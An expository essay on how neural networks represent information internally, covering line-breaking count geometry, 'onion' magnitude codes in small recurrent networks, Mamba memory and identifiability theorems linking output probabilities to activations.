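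T-Tech's web page calls the curve in Llama a helix because its first two components turn by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, but a simple arch can produce nearly the same figure. The points (cos t, cos 2t), with t running from 0 to 180 degrees, lie on a parabola but turn through 270 degrees around the centre, or 1.8 degrees per step for 150 counts. The single line width is also a problem, because when every line is about 150 characters long, the number of characters remaining is roughly 150 minus the count, and the probes cannot show which of the two numbers a model stores.

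The replication included no interventions and no tests of attention heads. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama 3.1 8B. When they removed the three main count components at layer 5, the model's line breaks fell much further from the correct width, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. This confirms that Llama uses this count subspace, but nobody has yet shown that it compares count and width with boundary heads like Haiku's.

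### A decision with many possible shapes behind it

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at one fixed width. A curve for the character count formed as the predictions became accurate, and removing it did more damage later in training. So learning to predict line breaks can produce a curve. The word co-occurrence statistics that may explain the month circle are not an obvious cause here, because the count is not a word.

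But the output does not require a particular shape. The earlier layers could store the count on a line, a helix or a 150-cornered simplex, and the model could still give the same probabilities as long as later layers can recover n − r. These shapes differ in how well they resist noise and how easily attention can compare values stored on them, which are matters of internal computation.

Todd and colleagues' training experiments support this. They fine-tuned small additions to Llama's weights in two ways, then measured how far the predicted line breaks were from the correct width and how closely the count activations followed an ideal helix. Fine-tuning on the correct output reduced the average error from 13.5 to 4.6 characters, while the R² of the helix fit rose only from 0.69 to 0.73. Fine-tuning only on the helix's shape raised the R² to 0.93 but reduced the error less, to 7.3 characters.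 Copying the improved helix coordinates from either version into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9 characters. The model can therefore become much better at breaking lines with almost no change in how closely its count follows a helix.

Even when a model must output the count itself, its output layer may not use the count it has represented. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues studied models that give wrong answers to single-digit counting questions. Linear probes could still find the correct count at the final layer, but the subspace encoding it was perpendicular to the digits' unembedding vectors, so it could not affect their logits. Small changes to the unembedding matrix improved accuracy by up to 80 per cent across six models. In line-breaking, the softmax likewise gives the newline decision a direction but does not determine how the model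 represents the character count used to make it.

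## How can a network store a sequence by magnitude?

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of tokens. The smallest networks repeated nearly all the sequences correctly, but a linear probe could recover almost none of the stored sequences. We might have expected the log-odds argument to cover every stored token, because these networks have to output all of them, one after another, whereas Haiku never has to output the character count it keeps.

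In an onion representation, the network stores the tokens along the same directions, but at a different scale for each position in the sequence, and adds their vectors together. To read a token stored at a small scale, it first has to remove the tokens stored at larger scales, one at a time.

### The network and the task

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, which it updates at each step. It can't look back at earlier tokens as a transformer can, so the state has to hold everything the network will need later. Csordás and colleagues used the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a design from 2014. From the new token's vector x and the old state h, it calculates

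z = σ(W₁x + U₁h + b₁)

r = σ(W₂x + U₂h + b₂)

u = tanh(W₃x + U₃(r ⊙ h) + b₃)

new h = (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ u

The function σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The vector u is a candidate for the new state, and r controls how much of the old state goes into u. In each channel (entry of the state), the update gate z sets how much of the old value the candidate replaces. The output is a softmax of a linear map of the state, so the state is both the network's memory and its final activation.

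In the repeat task, the network receives between one and nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols, followed by a start marker. It then has to output the same tokens in the same order, with each output token becoming its next input. The researchers trained networks with 48 to 1,024 channels on a million sequences, five networks of each size, and tested them on 5,000 new sequences. Even the smallest networks repeated 95 per cent of the sequences without a mistake. The analysis concerns the network's state just after the last token, because all its information about the sequence has to pass through that state.

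### Looking for subspaces

The obvious linear solution is to store each position in its own subspace. To test for this, the researchers swapped parts of two states. Suppose one state comes from f, d, g, c and the other from b, k, a, m. If the first and third positions have their own subspaces, copying the contents of those subspaces from the second state to the first should make the network output b, d, a, c. Distributed alignment search, the method that later located the starting month in Llama, found the best subspaces by rotating the state and assigning each rotated dimension to one position or to none.

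Alternatively, the network could store pairs of neighbouring tokens. After it outputs d and receives d as its next input, it could look for a stored pair that begins with d and output the other member. Pairs alone are not enough when a token occurs twice, because in d, a, d, c the token after d could be a or c. To test whether the network stores pairs, the researchers changed one token at a time by swapping the subspaces of both pairs that contain it.

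The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence. The last column is for the onion hypothesis, which came third.

| Channels | Task accuracy | Position subspaces | Pair subspaces | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
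| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The largest networks have a subspace for each position, and the middle sizes mostly fit the pair hypothesis. Neither hypothesis explains the networks with 48 and 64 channels. The position test is harder than the others because it replaces about half the tokens at once, but the pair test replaces only one and still fails on these networks. The search method can find subspaces in networks this small, since the pair test succeeded 95 per cent of the time when Csordás and colleagues trained 64-channel networks without feeding their outputs back.

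### Gates that close together

The update gates suggested the third hypothesis. In a network with 1,024 channels, different groups of gates closed sharply at different positions, so each token stayed frozen in its own channels. In a network with 64 channels, all the gates closed gradually and at the same time.

Gradual closing can give each position its own scale. Suppose the gate is 0.9 for the first token, 0.265 for the second and 0.096 for the third, in every channel. If we ignore the old state's influence on the candidate u, the final state is about

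0.60u₁ + 0.24u₂ + 0.096u₃

so each token has 0.4 times the weight of the one before it. If the gate stayed at 0.5, the weights would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the last token would be the most prominent. The gates have to close for the first token to stay on top.

The onion intervention tests whether these scales are enough to locate a token. It has one trained vector for each of the 30 symbols. To change the token at position j, it adds

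s ⊙ (new vector − old vector), with s = gγʲ + βj + b

to the state. The numbers g, γ, β and b differ between channels but are the same for all tokens and sequences. With 64 channels, this worked 87 per cent of the time.

As a control, the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, which reduces s to j plus a constant. Training can still adjust the symbol vectors, so this version can fit nearly any straight-line change of scale with position. It reached only 21 per cent, so the scale has to follow a curve such as an exponential decay.

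### Three tokens in two dimensions

A small example shows how the decoding works. Give three tokens the vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (−1, 0), and give the three positions the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence b, a, c becomes

b + 0.1a + 0.01c = (0.09, 1).

At each step, we score every token by the dot product of its vector with the state, output the token with the highest score, and subtract that token's vector, multiplied by the scale for its position, from the state.

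| State | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 1 | −0.09 | b | (0, 1) |
| (0.09, 0) | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 | a | (0.1, 0) |
| (−0.01, 0) | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | c | (−0.01, 0) |

The state ends at zero. We can also do the onion intervention by hand. To change the second token from a to c, we add 0.1(c − a) = (−0.2, 0), which gives (−0.11, 1), the state for b, c, c.

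Csordás and colleagues built a model of this kind with a fixed ratio of 0.4 between successive scales. They chose a ratio below 0.5 so that the scales of the later tokens could never add up to more than the scale of the current one. At 0.4, they add up to at most 0.67 of it. Training adjusted only the token vectors and the output layer. At the start marker, the scale jumps to −1, so the rule that added tokens to the state now subtracts them. All five trained copies were perfect on the test sequences.

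The last token's lead in the table is only 0.01, so a softmax on these scores would give c a probability of 0.337, hardly more than the others. Multiplying all the scores by 500 would raise it to 0.993. The output layer therefore needs large weights, or the network has to enlarge the state as it goes.

### No linear readout finds the second token

Now keep only the tokens a and c and two positions, with scales 1 and 0.1. There are four possible states:

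| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |
| a, c | (0.9, 0) |
| c, a | (−0.9, 0) |
| c, c | (−1.1, 0) |

The sign of the first coordinate gives the first token. For the second token, a linear readout would need a score for a and a score for c, each a linear function of the state plus a constant. Let L be the score of a minus the score of c. It has to be positive at (1.1, 0) and at (−0.9, 0), where the second token is a. But

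(0.9, 0) = 0.9·(1.1, 0) + 0.1·(−0.9, 0)

so the value of L at (0.9, 0) is the same weighted average of two positive numbers. It is positive too, although the second token there is c. No choice of weights or constants avoids this.

The proof doesn't depend on a and c being opposites. For any two vectors and any ratio ε between 0 and 1,

a + εc = (1 − ε)(a + εa) + ε(c + εa).

The state for the sequence a, c is therefore a weighted average of two states whose second token is a. This is true for any number of dimensions and any choice of token vectors. The proof extends to longer sequences if we hold the other positions fixed and let ε be the ratio of the scales at any two positions. It covers every token except the one with the largest scale.

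However, the proof assumes that a position has the same scale in every channel. Suppose two channels both represent a as 1 and c as −1, but the second position has a scale of 0.1 in one channel and 0.9 in the other. If x and y are the values of the two tokens, the channels hold x + 0.1y and x + 0.9y. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.8y, so a linear readout recovers the second token exactly.

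The formula for the onion intervention allows a different decay in each channel, so it also covers this linear case. The intervention scores 0.94 on networks with 1,024 channels, where every position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest a similar reason for this, that a mixture of decay rates can imitate gates that close sharply at different times. The intervention's success in small networks therefore does not establish a non-linear code on its own. The stronger evidence is that the linear tests fail in those networks and that the gates close at the same time.

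### The token that is due and the tokens that wait

When the network is about to output b, the output matrix multiplies the state, so the fourth premise of the log-odds argument holds. The log-odds of b against a or c are linear in the state, as the identity requires. The third premise fails because the next token does not reveal the tokens that come after it. Once the GRU has removed b with a non-linear update, a is next and becomes linearly readable. So the argument requires each token to be linearly readable only at the step when the network outputs it.

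Training does constrain the waiting tokens in another way, since they must not make the current output wrong. In the example, they change the scores slightly, so b's score exceeds a's by 0.91 for the sequence b, a, c and by 1.09 for b, c, a. This difference is harmless if the output weights are large enough to make b almost certain in both cases. An onion limits the interference by storing the waiting tokens at small magnitudes. A network with more channels can store them in directions that don't affect the current output.

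Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, found a different way to limit it. Their networks had to output each input number after a fixed delay, without receiving their own outputs. When the update is linear, the state is a sum over past inputs,

h = w₀·(current input) + w₁·(input one step ago) + w₂·(input two steps ago) + …

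where each direction w depends only on the age of the input. Networks with two-dimensional states learned to shrink and rotate old inputs at every step, so the directions formed a spiral towards zero. A ReLU at the output sets negative values to zero, so half of the plane had no effect. When inputs were rare, a network could pack many of the waiting ones into this half. Both direction and size can therefore change with age in a recurrent memory, without either being a pure code for position.

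### Feeding the outputs back

Choosing a single token at the output turns a noisy reading of the state into an exact one. Feeding that token back gives the GRU a clean copy to subtract. To test how much the onion depends on this feedback, Csordás and colleagues trained a second set of networks that received a blank token at each output step. They also trained several decoders to recover the sequence from the state. The results are for 64 channels and count only sequences recovered in full.

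| Decoder | Networks with feedback | Networks without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Small non-linear network, all positions at once | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| New GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| New GRU without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |

The onion probe identifies the top token with a small classifier, subtracts that token's vector at a learned scale, and repeats. Like the onion intervention, it also works on networks with a linear code, so the difference between the columns in the first two rows is more informative.

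The researchers explain the onion by a lack of room. A linear code would require the network to distinguish 270 directions, one for each of the 30 tokens at each of the 9 positions, while an onion needs only 30. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks without feedback fitted a mostly linear code into the same 64 channels. In principle, even 18 dimensions would be enough, because each position could have its own plane, with the 30 tokens arranged in a polygon, as the weekdays can be. Room does seem to matter at 48 channels, where networks without feedback had trouble with the task and networks with feedback did not. Feedback makes the onion available as a second solution, and training tends to find it in small networks.

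They also conclude that an onion can't be decoded without feedback, which is too strong. The new GRU without feedback recovered a quarter of the sequences, and a large enough non-linear function could recover every sequence that has a distinct state. The results show that such a function is hard to learn. The log-odds argument also predicts that once the start marker has arrived, a linear probe should find the first token even though it can't find the rest. Scores for whole sequences don't test this prediction.

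### Is a sum of scaled vectors still linear?

The state in the example is a sum of vectors, so we could describe it using one linear feature, or direction, per token. 64 channels have room for 30 perpendicular token vectors, and if the vectors are perpendicular, a linear probe can measure how much of each token the state contains. For b, a, c the amounts are 1 of b, 0.1 of a and 0.01 of c. If a occurs in the first and third positions, its amount is 1.01. The digits of each token's amount therefore show where it occurs.

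The interventions can't rule out this description, because changing the second token from a to c is the same operation as lowering the amount of a by 0.1 and raising that of c by 0.1. But the network has to output tokens by position, and the proof shows that the identity of the second token is not a linear function of the state. Olah's looser sense of "linear", in which a longer vector is a stronger instance of the same feature, doesn't fit either. Making 0.1a ten times longer puts a in the first position instead of making the second token more strongly a.

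The size of the networks limits the finding more than this question of definition does. Language models have thousands of dimensions, and GRUs much smaller than that already used subspaces instead of the onion. Csordás and colleagues reply that language models also have far more features to store, so they could need to share dimensions just as much. That is reasonable, but a transformer's attention layers can fetch each earlier token from that token's residual stream, which removes much of the need to pack a sequence into one vector.

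The repeat task also suits an onion unusually well, because the network outputs the tokens in a fixed order and never has to reach the fifth token without removing the first four. The researchers acknowledge that onions cannot serve as a general memory with access in any order. Because the tokens are random, every combination occurs, as the proof requires. In ordinary text many combinations never occur, so a linear readout might work on the ones that do. One trained network is enough to refute the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but it doesn't show how common the exceptions are.

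### What normalisation removes

Most layers of a transformer normalise the activation before they use it, which might seem to rule out magnitude codes. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) breaks the standard method, LayerNorm, into two steps. The first subtracts the mean entry from every entry, and the second rescales the result to length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. RMSNorm, a common alternative, omits the subtraction. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that the subtraction is redundant in trained models, and that activations in RMSNorm models are already nearly perpendicular, on average, to the direction the subtraction would remove.

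Tripling the whole activation doesn't change the output of either kind of normalisation, so a code that relied only on total length would be lost. An onion code depends on the ratios between its parts, which normalisation preserves. For example, RMSNorm turns the state (0.09, 1) into (0.127, 1.409), and the first coordinate is still 0.09 times the second. The smaller radius for uncertain weekdays in Llama can survive in the same way, as long as the rest of the residual stream keeps its size.

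Normalisation can help with the small lead of the last token. When only (−0.01, 0) remains, RMSNorm enlarges it to (−1.414, 0), the same length as a token stored at full scale. Csordás and colleagues report that adding LayerNorm to the onion probe's classifier greatly sped up its training, and this enlargement may be part of the reason. The subtraction still has to use the original state, where the scales are intact. A transformer would allow this, since its layers typically read a normalised copy of the residual stream and add their output to the original.

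### How many tokens fit in one number?

Rounding limits how many tokens an onion can hold. bf16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps about eight binary digits, so a value just above 1 can be off by up to 0.0039. If each token's scale is 0.4 times the previous one, starting from 1, the seventh token has a scale of 0.0041, just above that error, and the eighth has a scale of 0.0016, which is below it. A single channel could therefore hold about seven tokens in bf16, or about 19 in the usual 32-bit format.

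Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that their networks easily learned onions with nine positions in bf16. They suggest that many redundant channels work as an ensemble. If rounding affects the channels differently, combining them could give a more precise reading than any single channel.

A network can have enough total capacity to store a sequence even if each channel is imprecise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper limit of (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable states when each of m coordinates lies between −R and R and two values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable. Nine tokens from 30 symbols can form about 2 × 10¹³ sequences, while 64 channels with only two distinguishable values each allow 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states. Precision does limit how many tokens can share the same directions, but a network with enough channels can avoid that limit by spreading the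 tokens across different directions.

### Mamba and other recurrent memories

State-space models compete with transformers by keeping a recurrent state of fixed size. In Mamba, one of the best-known, the update is roughly

new h = exp(ΔA)·h + Δ·B·x

where A makes the state decay, B determines where in the state the input goes, and Δ is a gate. As *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains, a large Δ nearly wipes the old state in favour of the new token, and a small Δ keeps the old state and mostly ignores the token.

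Repeated decay gives tokens different scales. In *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026), the contribution of an old input is multiplied by every decay factor since it arrived, so it fades over long texts. With a factor of 0.5 at each step, three tokens would end up at scales of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The last token would have the largest scale, but the repeat task needs the opposite order. A GRU can reverse the order because its gates depend on the old state, which can track the position. Mamba's gates depend only on the current token's activation, so an earlier block would need to add the position to that activation to produce an onion in the right order.

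Mamba can also store tokens by direction. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a circuit that attaches a key vector to each item it stores. To retrieve an item, the circuit multiplies the state by a query vector. The item whose key matches the query keeps nearly its full strength, while the others almost vanish because their keys are nearly perpendicular to the query. Unlike an onion, this circuit can retrieve items in any order.

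*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) provides some evidence about what a trained Mamba keeps in its state. It used lenses, tools that translate internal vectors into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. One prompt mentioned Seattle's Space Needle and asked about the northern border of the U.S. state it is in, without naming the city. In block 28 of Mamba-2, "Seattle" ranked first in the recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, which leads to the output, it dropped out of the top 100 in every block while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. The city remained readable with the lens in the recurrent state even while it was not needed for the output, which we would not expect of the inner layers of an onion.

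No later study seems to have tested directly for onions in LSTMs (close relatives of the GRU), state-space models or transformers. Csordás and colleagues suspected that onions would occur in other gated networks but examined only GRUs. Theirs is still the only onion in the table of findings from Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey.

Some studies of recurrent memory could not have found an onion representation because they compared only linear alternatives. For example, *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) studied networks that compare each object with one from a few steps earlier, and all three of its hypotheses place the memories in subspaces. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) measured distances instead. The memories in its networks lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and distances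 on that surface changed as the networks retrieved them. Measuring distances should also detect a memory that shrinks while the network stores it.

### A stack in a single number

The idea of storing a sequence at decreasing scales is older than the GRU. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) used it in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* to prove that a recurrent network with about a thousand units can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They needed unlimited memory in a fixed number of units, so they used a single number to store a whole stack, which is a list where items can be added or removed only at the top.

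They wrote the number in base 4, using the digit 1 for a binary 0 and the digit 3 for a binary 1, with the top of the stack first. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes

q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859.

To read the top symbol, the network calculates 4q − 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Here 4q − 2 is 1.44, which clips to 1. To remove that symbol, the network calculates 4q − 3, which leaves 0.4375, or 1/4 + 3/16, the encoding of the stack 0, 1. Reading the top symbol again gives −0.25, which clips to 0.

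The missing digits leave a gap between stacks with a 0 on top, whose values are below 1/2, and stacks with a 1 on top, whose values are at least 3/4. A clipped straight line can therefore tell them apart. In ordinary binary notation, the two groups can come arbitrarily close, so no clipped line of fixed slope would work for all of them. The gap serves the same purpose as a scale ratio below 0.5 in an onion. The proof about linear readouts also applies, with a ratio of 1/4, so the network can read the second symbol only after removing the first.

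This network doesn't need its outputs fed back, because it identifies and subtracts the top symbol internally. With only two symbols, one clipped unit is enough to do this. A GRU without feedback would have to identify one of 30 symbols inside its own update, which may explain why those networks learned a linear code instead. Siegelmann and Sontag also set the weights by hand and assumed unlimited precision, so their theorem shows what a recurrent network can do in principle but isn't evidence that training would produce such a network.

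### Peeling as a search method

An ordinary sparse autoencoder computes all its feature strengths in one step, so it is poorly suited to finding the inner layers of an onion. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces that step with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the dictionary vector with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that vector's contribution, and repeats on what remains. The paper cites onions as one motivation for this method and tests it on artificial hierarchies and vision models.

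Standard matching pursuit would fail on the three-token example. Starting from (0.09, 1), it picks b and leaves (0.09, 0). It then picks a and removes everything along that line, including the trace of c. The paper proves that the remainder is always perpendicular to the vector just removed. The onion probe avoids this problem by subtracting exactly 0.1a, which requires knowing the scale of each position. Repeated tokens cause a similar problem. For the sequence a, a, matching pursuit finds a single a with a strength of 1.1, and recognizing this as two tokens also requires knowing the scales.

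Step-by-step decoders should recover more from a small activation than a single linear readout does. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, when k of d features are active at once, one linear readout that works for every combination needs a width that grows roughly as k²·log d, while methods that solve for the active features need about k·log(d/k). For nine tokens among 270 combinations of symbol and position, these formulas give about 450 and 31, ignoring the unknown constants. The small GRUs have 48 or 64 channels. This comparison is only suggestive, because the formulas cover any nine features with any strengths, and the 64-channel networks without feedback solved the task with a mostly linear code. A more direct test would be to apply a decoder with one learned scale per position to the recurrent state of a trained Mamba model and check whether it recovers tokens that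 a linear probe misses.

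## Which concepts does the output constrain, and at which layer?

A GRU that stores a sequence as an onion only has to make each token linearly readable at the step when it outputs that token. We can look for a similar rule for networks in general by asking how much the activations of two language models can differ if the models give exactly the same next-token probabilities after every text. The outputs don't constrain anything that can differ between two such models.

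### Two models with the same probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that the final activations of two such models are related by a linear map if the vocabulary is varied enough. They call this property linear identifiability.

A small example carries the whole proof. Suppose the first model has two-dimensional activations (x, y), and its difference vectors are (0, 2) for "king" minus "queen" and (3, 0) for "king" minus "man". By the softmax identity, the two log-odds are 2y and 3x. The second model gives the same probabilities, but its difference vectors for the same pairs are (1, 1) and (0, 3). Its activation (a, b) must therefore satisfy

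a + b = 2y

3b = 3x

so b = x and a = 2y − x. These equations hold for every text, so the same linear map always turns the first model's activation into the second's. For example, (1.5, 0.5) becomes (−0.5, 1.5).

With M dimensions, the proof needs M pairs of tokens. Stack their difference vectors as the rows of a matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Equal log-odds mean that

L·f(x) = L′·f′(x)

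for every text x. If the M difference vectors are linearly independent in each model, both matrices are invertible, and

f′(x) = L′⁻¹·L·f(x).

The matrix L′⁻¹·L doesn't depend on the text. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement for enough independent difference vectors the diversity condition. Meeting it takes at least M + 1 tokens, which a language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions easily has.

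Roeder and colleagues also trained a word-prediction model twice with two-dimensional activations. The two sets of activations looked different when plotted, but nearly coincided after a linear map. They report that the match improves with more data, larger networks and longer training.

### What the outputs fix at the final layer

Stretching or shearing the unembedding vectors, with a compensating change to the activations, leaves every probability the same. By the theorem, under the diversity condition, the only other change that does this is shifting all the unembedding vectors by the same amount.

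A linear map of this kind takes lines to lines and planes to planes. It turns a circle into an ellipse and keeps the days in the same order around it. If a linear probe can read a concept in one model, another linear probe can read it in the other. So if one model's final activations for weekdays lie on a line and another's lie on a circle, their weekday probabilities can't all match.

The outputs don't fix angles or lengths. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (−1, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), so two perpendicular vectors of equal length are now 135 degrees apart and differ in length. The outputs therefore can't explain why features at the final layer would be nearly perpendicular. They also don't determine whether the radius of the weekday circle is larger for Monday than for Thursday, although they do fix the ratio between two activations on the same ray.

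The theorem doesn't pick out meaningful concepts either. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) point out that the difference between two random strings of characters could be parallel to the difference between two others. They prove that difference vectors are parallel, in the part of the space that affects the output, exactly when the log-odds of the two pairs keep the same ratio in every context. Suppose the log-odds of "king" against "queen" are 1.0 after one text and 3.0 after another. For "man" against "woman" after the same texts, log-odds of 0.5 and 1.5 are compatible with a single gender direction, but 0.5 and 0.5 are not.

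So we could determine whether a concept has one direction at the final layer from the model's probabilities, without looking at its activations. The condition is looser than the constant odds that Jiang and colleagues assumed, because the odds can change from text to text as long as they change together.

If the diversity condition fails, part of the final activation may have no effect on the output. Suppose the activations have three coordinates but every unembedding difference has a zero in the third. The network could put anything in that coordinate, including the square of the first, without changing any output probability. Marconato and colleagues handle this case by separating out the dimensions that contribute to the dot products. Two models with the same outputs must have the same number of these dimensions, even if their activations have different total numbers of dimensions, and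 a linear map relates the two models' activations within them. Outside these dimensions, the activations can differ in any way.

The title of Marconato and colleagues' paper refers to a consequence of their theorem for linear properties. Suppose a linear probe on a model's final activation after any text can predict how the model would answer if the text were followed by "Is the text written in English?" Under suitable conditions, either every model with the same probabilities has this property or none does. The theorem doesn't show that any model has it. Marconato and colleagues set out to explain why linear properties recur across models, and they leave open why these properties arise.

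### When the probabilities only nearly match

No two trained models have identical outputs, and models with small differences in their outputs can have large differences in their activations. For example, one model could place the weekdays around a circle in calendar order, while another places each day two steps further round than the day before. In both models, the activation points exactly at the correct day. A linear map can't change the order of points around a circle, except to reverse it, so no linear map relates the two arrangements.

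The usual measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p·log(p/p′), which is zero when they are identical. As r, the scale of the logits, grows, the KL divergence between these two models shrinks:

| r | Probability of the correct day | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.956 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.018 |
| 30 | above 0.9999 | 0.0006 |

The models disagree about which wrong days are more likely, but those days all have low probability, and the KL divergence weights each disagreement by the day's probability. The difference would show up on a text that left the choice between Monday and Tuesday open. So the order of the days at the final layer depends mostly on texts where the model is uncertain about the day.

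*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result with a construction of this kind. In its numerical version, lengthening the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the activations, which is 1 when a linear map relates them, never rose above 0.001. The usual training loss is the KL divergence from the data plus a constant, so two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss and still arrange their activations differently.

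A similar result appeared in image classifiers with two-dimensional activations. In one training run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two classifiers had nearly the same test loss, but the KL divergence between them was 1.13, so their output probabilities were not close. This is evidence that equally good models can arrange classes differently, but not that models with nearly identical outputs can.

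A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues compare log-probabilities, so disagreements about unlikely tokens count in full. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, so for a model with 4,096 dimensions, ε must be below about 0.00012 for the bound to be useful. The bound was already uninformative for the image classifiers. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) also bases its guarantee on logits.

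Trained networks may do better than these worst cases. On an artificial task, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar outputs and activations across training runs. But the networks were tiny, with layers of 16 to 256 units and two-dimensional activations.

### Recoding an earlier layer

Earlier activations pass through further layers, which can undo much more than a linear change.

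We can apply any invertible function φ to every activation at some layer without changing the network's output probabilities, as long as we apply its inverse before any later component uses the result, including the attention heads of later tokens. The rest of the network then receives the same inputs as before.

For example, suppose an earlier activation is (u, v), and the sign of v tells whether a word is singular or plural. Let φ(u, v) = (u, v + u²), whose inverse is (u, v − u²). Here are six activations before and after:

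| | u = −2 | u = 0 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, before | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Plural, after | (−2, 5) | (0, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Singular, before | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Singular, after | (−2, 3) | (0, −1) | (2, 3) |

A linear probe can read v before the change, but no linear probe can afterwards. The point (0, 3) is halfway between two singular activations, so a probe that classifies both as singular must classify (0, 3) as singular too. But (0, 3) is also halfway between (0, 1) and (0, 5), and (0, 5) is halfway between two plural activations, so the probe must also classify (0, 3) as plural.

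The same argument works in reverse, since a suitable φ could turn an onion into a separate subspace for each position, or a curve into a straight line. Outputs alone therefore can't show whether an earlier layer is linear. They also don't determine what information an earlier layer contains, because later layers can discard it. For example, Llama computes separate sums of 9 and 21 for the same answer, September.

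Any theorem about earlier layers needs assumptions about the layers themselves. Nielsen and colleagues described the problem as open in 2025. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) claims the first general result for arbitrary layers. The result assumes a bi-Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a function can stretch or shrink distances. This condition is hard to check in a trained network.

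### What favours linear features before the final layer

The recoded network is possible but wasteful. To apply φ⁻¹, a transformer layer would have to use neurons to compute u² and subtract it, with no benefit. This suggests several reasons for features to be linear at earlier layers, none of which follows from the softmax.

One reason is that attention heads and MLP neurons both start by multiplying their input by matrices. All later layers can therefore read a linear feature directly, while a feature stored as v + u² has to be decoded first.

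Another reason is that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there, in the same coordinates, unless a later layer removes or overwrites it. If the unembedding will use a concept, it may be simplest for an early layer to write it in the form that the unembedding reads. This extends the log-odds argument to earlier layers, but only for concepts that the unembedding will read at that token. It doesn't apply to a character count that a later step will turn into a newline decision.

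Capacity can favour either kind of code, since the small GRUs used onion representations and the larger ones used separate subspaces. Text statistics can also favour either parallel differences or circles in word embeddings.

Even where a linear code works better than the alternatives, a feature can span more than one direction. A matrix can extract a weekday's two coordinates on a circle as easily as one coordinate on a line. Attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku use matrices this way when they rotate one curve to compare it with another.

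The evidence that training favours linear codes is weaker than these arguments. The most direct evidence comes from a small artificial task on which trained transformers represented the hidden state linearly. Someone else then set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the same task perfectly without a linear representation. Neither the task nor the architecture required linearity, so training must have favoured it.

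Marconato and colleagues offer less direct evidence that the parts of a model's activations and unembedding vectors that don't affect the output are probably small. Researchers often see parallel word differences when they plot the main principal components of these vectors. If the parts that don't affect the output were large and distorted, they would dominate the plots and hide the parallel lines. The output probabilities don't require these parts to be small, and Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may be responsible.

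Neither observation identifies the cause. In August 2026, *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) stated that researchers still did not fully understand why token prediction produces broadly useful representations. One could test the first reason by training networks that differ only in how many later layers can read a given activation.

### Different beliefs, same prediction

A model may also need information that has no effect on the next token but matters for later ones. The artificial task comes from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which studies this problem.

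They generate text with a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. A reader sees only the tokens and has to infer the state. The reader's belief state is the list of probabilities for the hidden states given the tokens so far. When a new token x arrives, the belief η changes to

η′ = η·T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η·T⁽ˣ⁾)

where the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the machine emits x and moves to state j when it is in state i. This is Bayes' rule.

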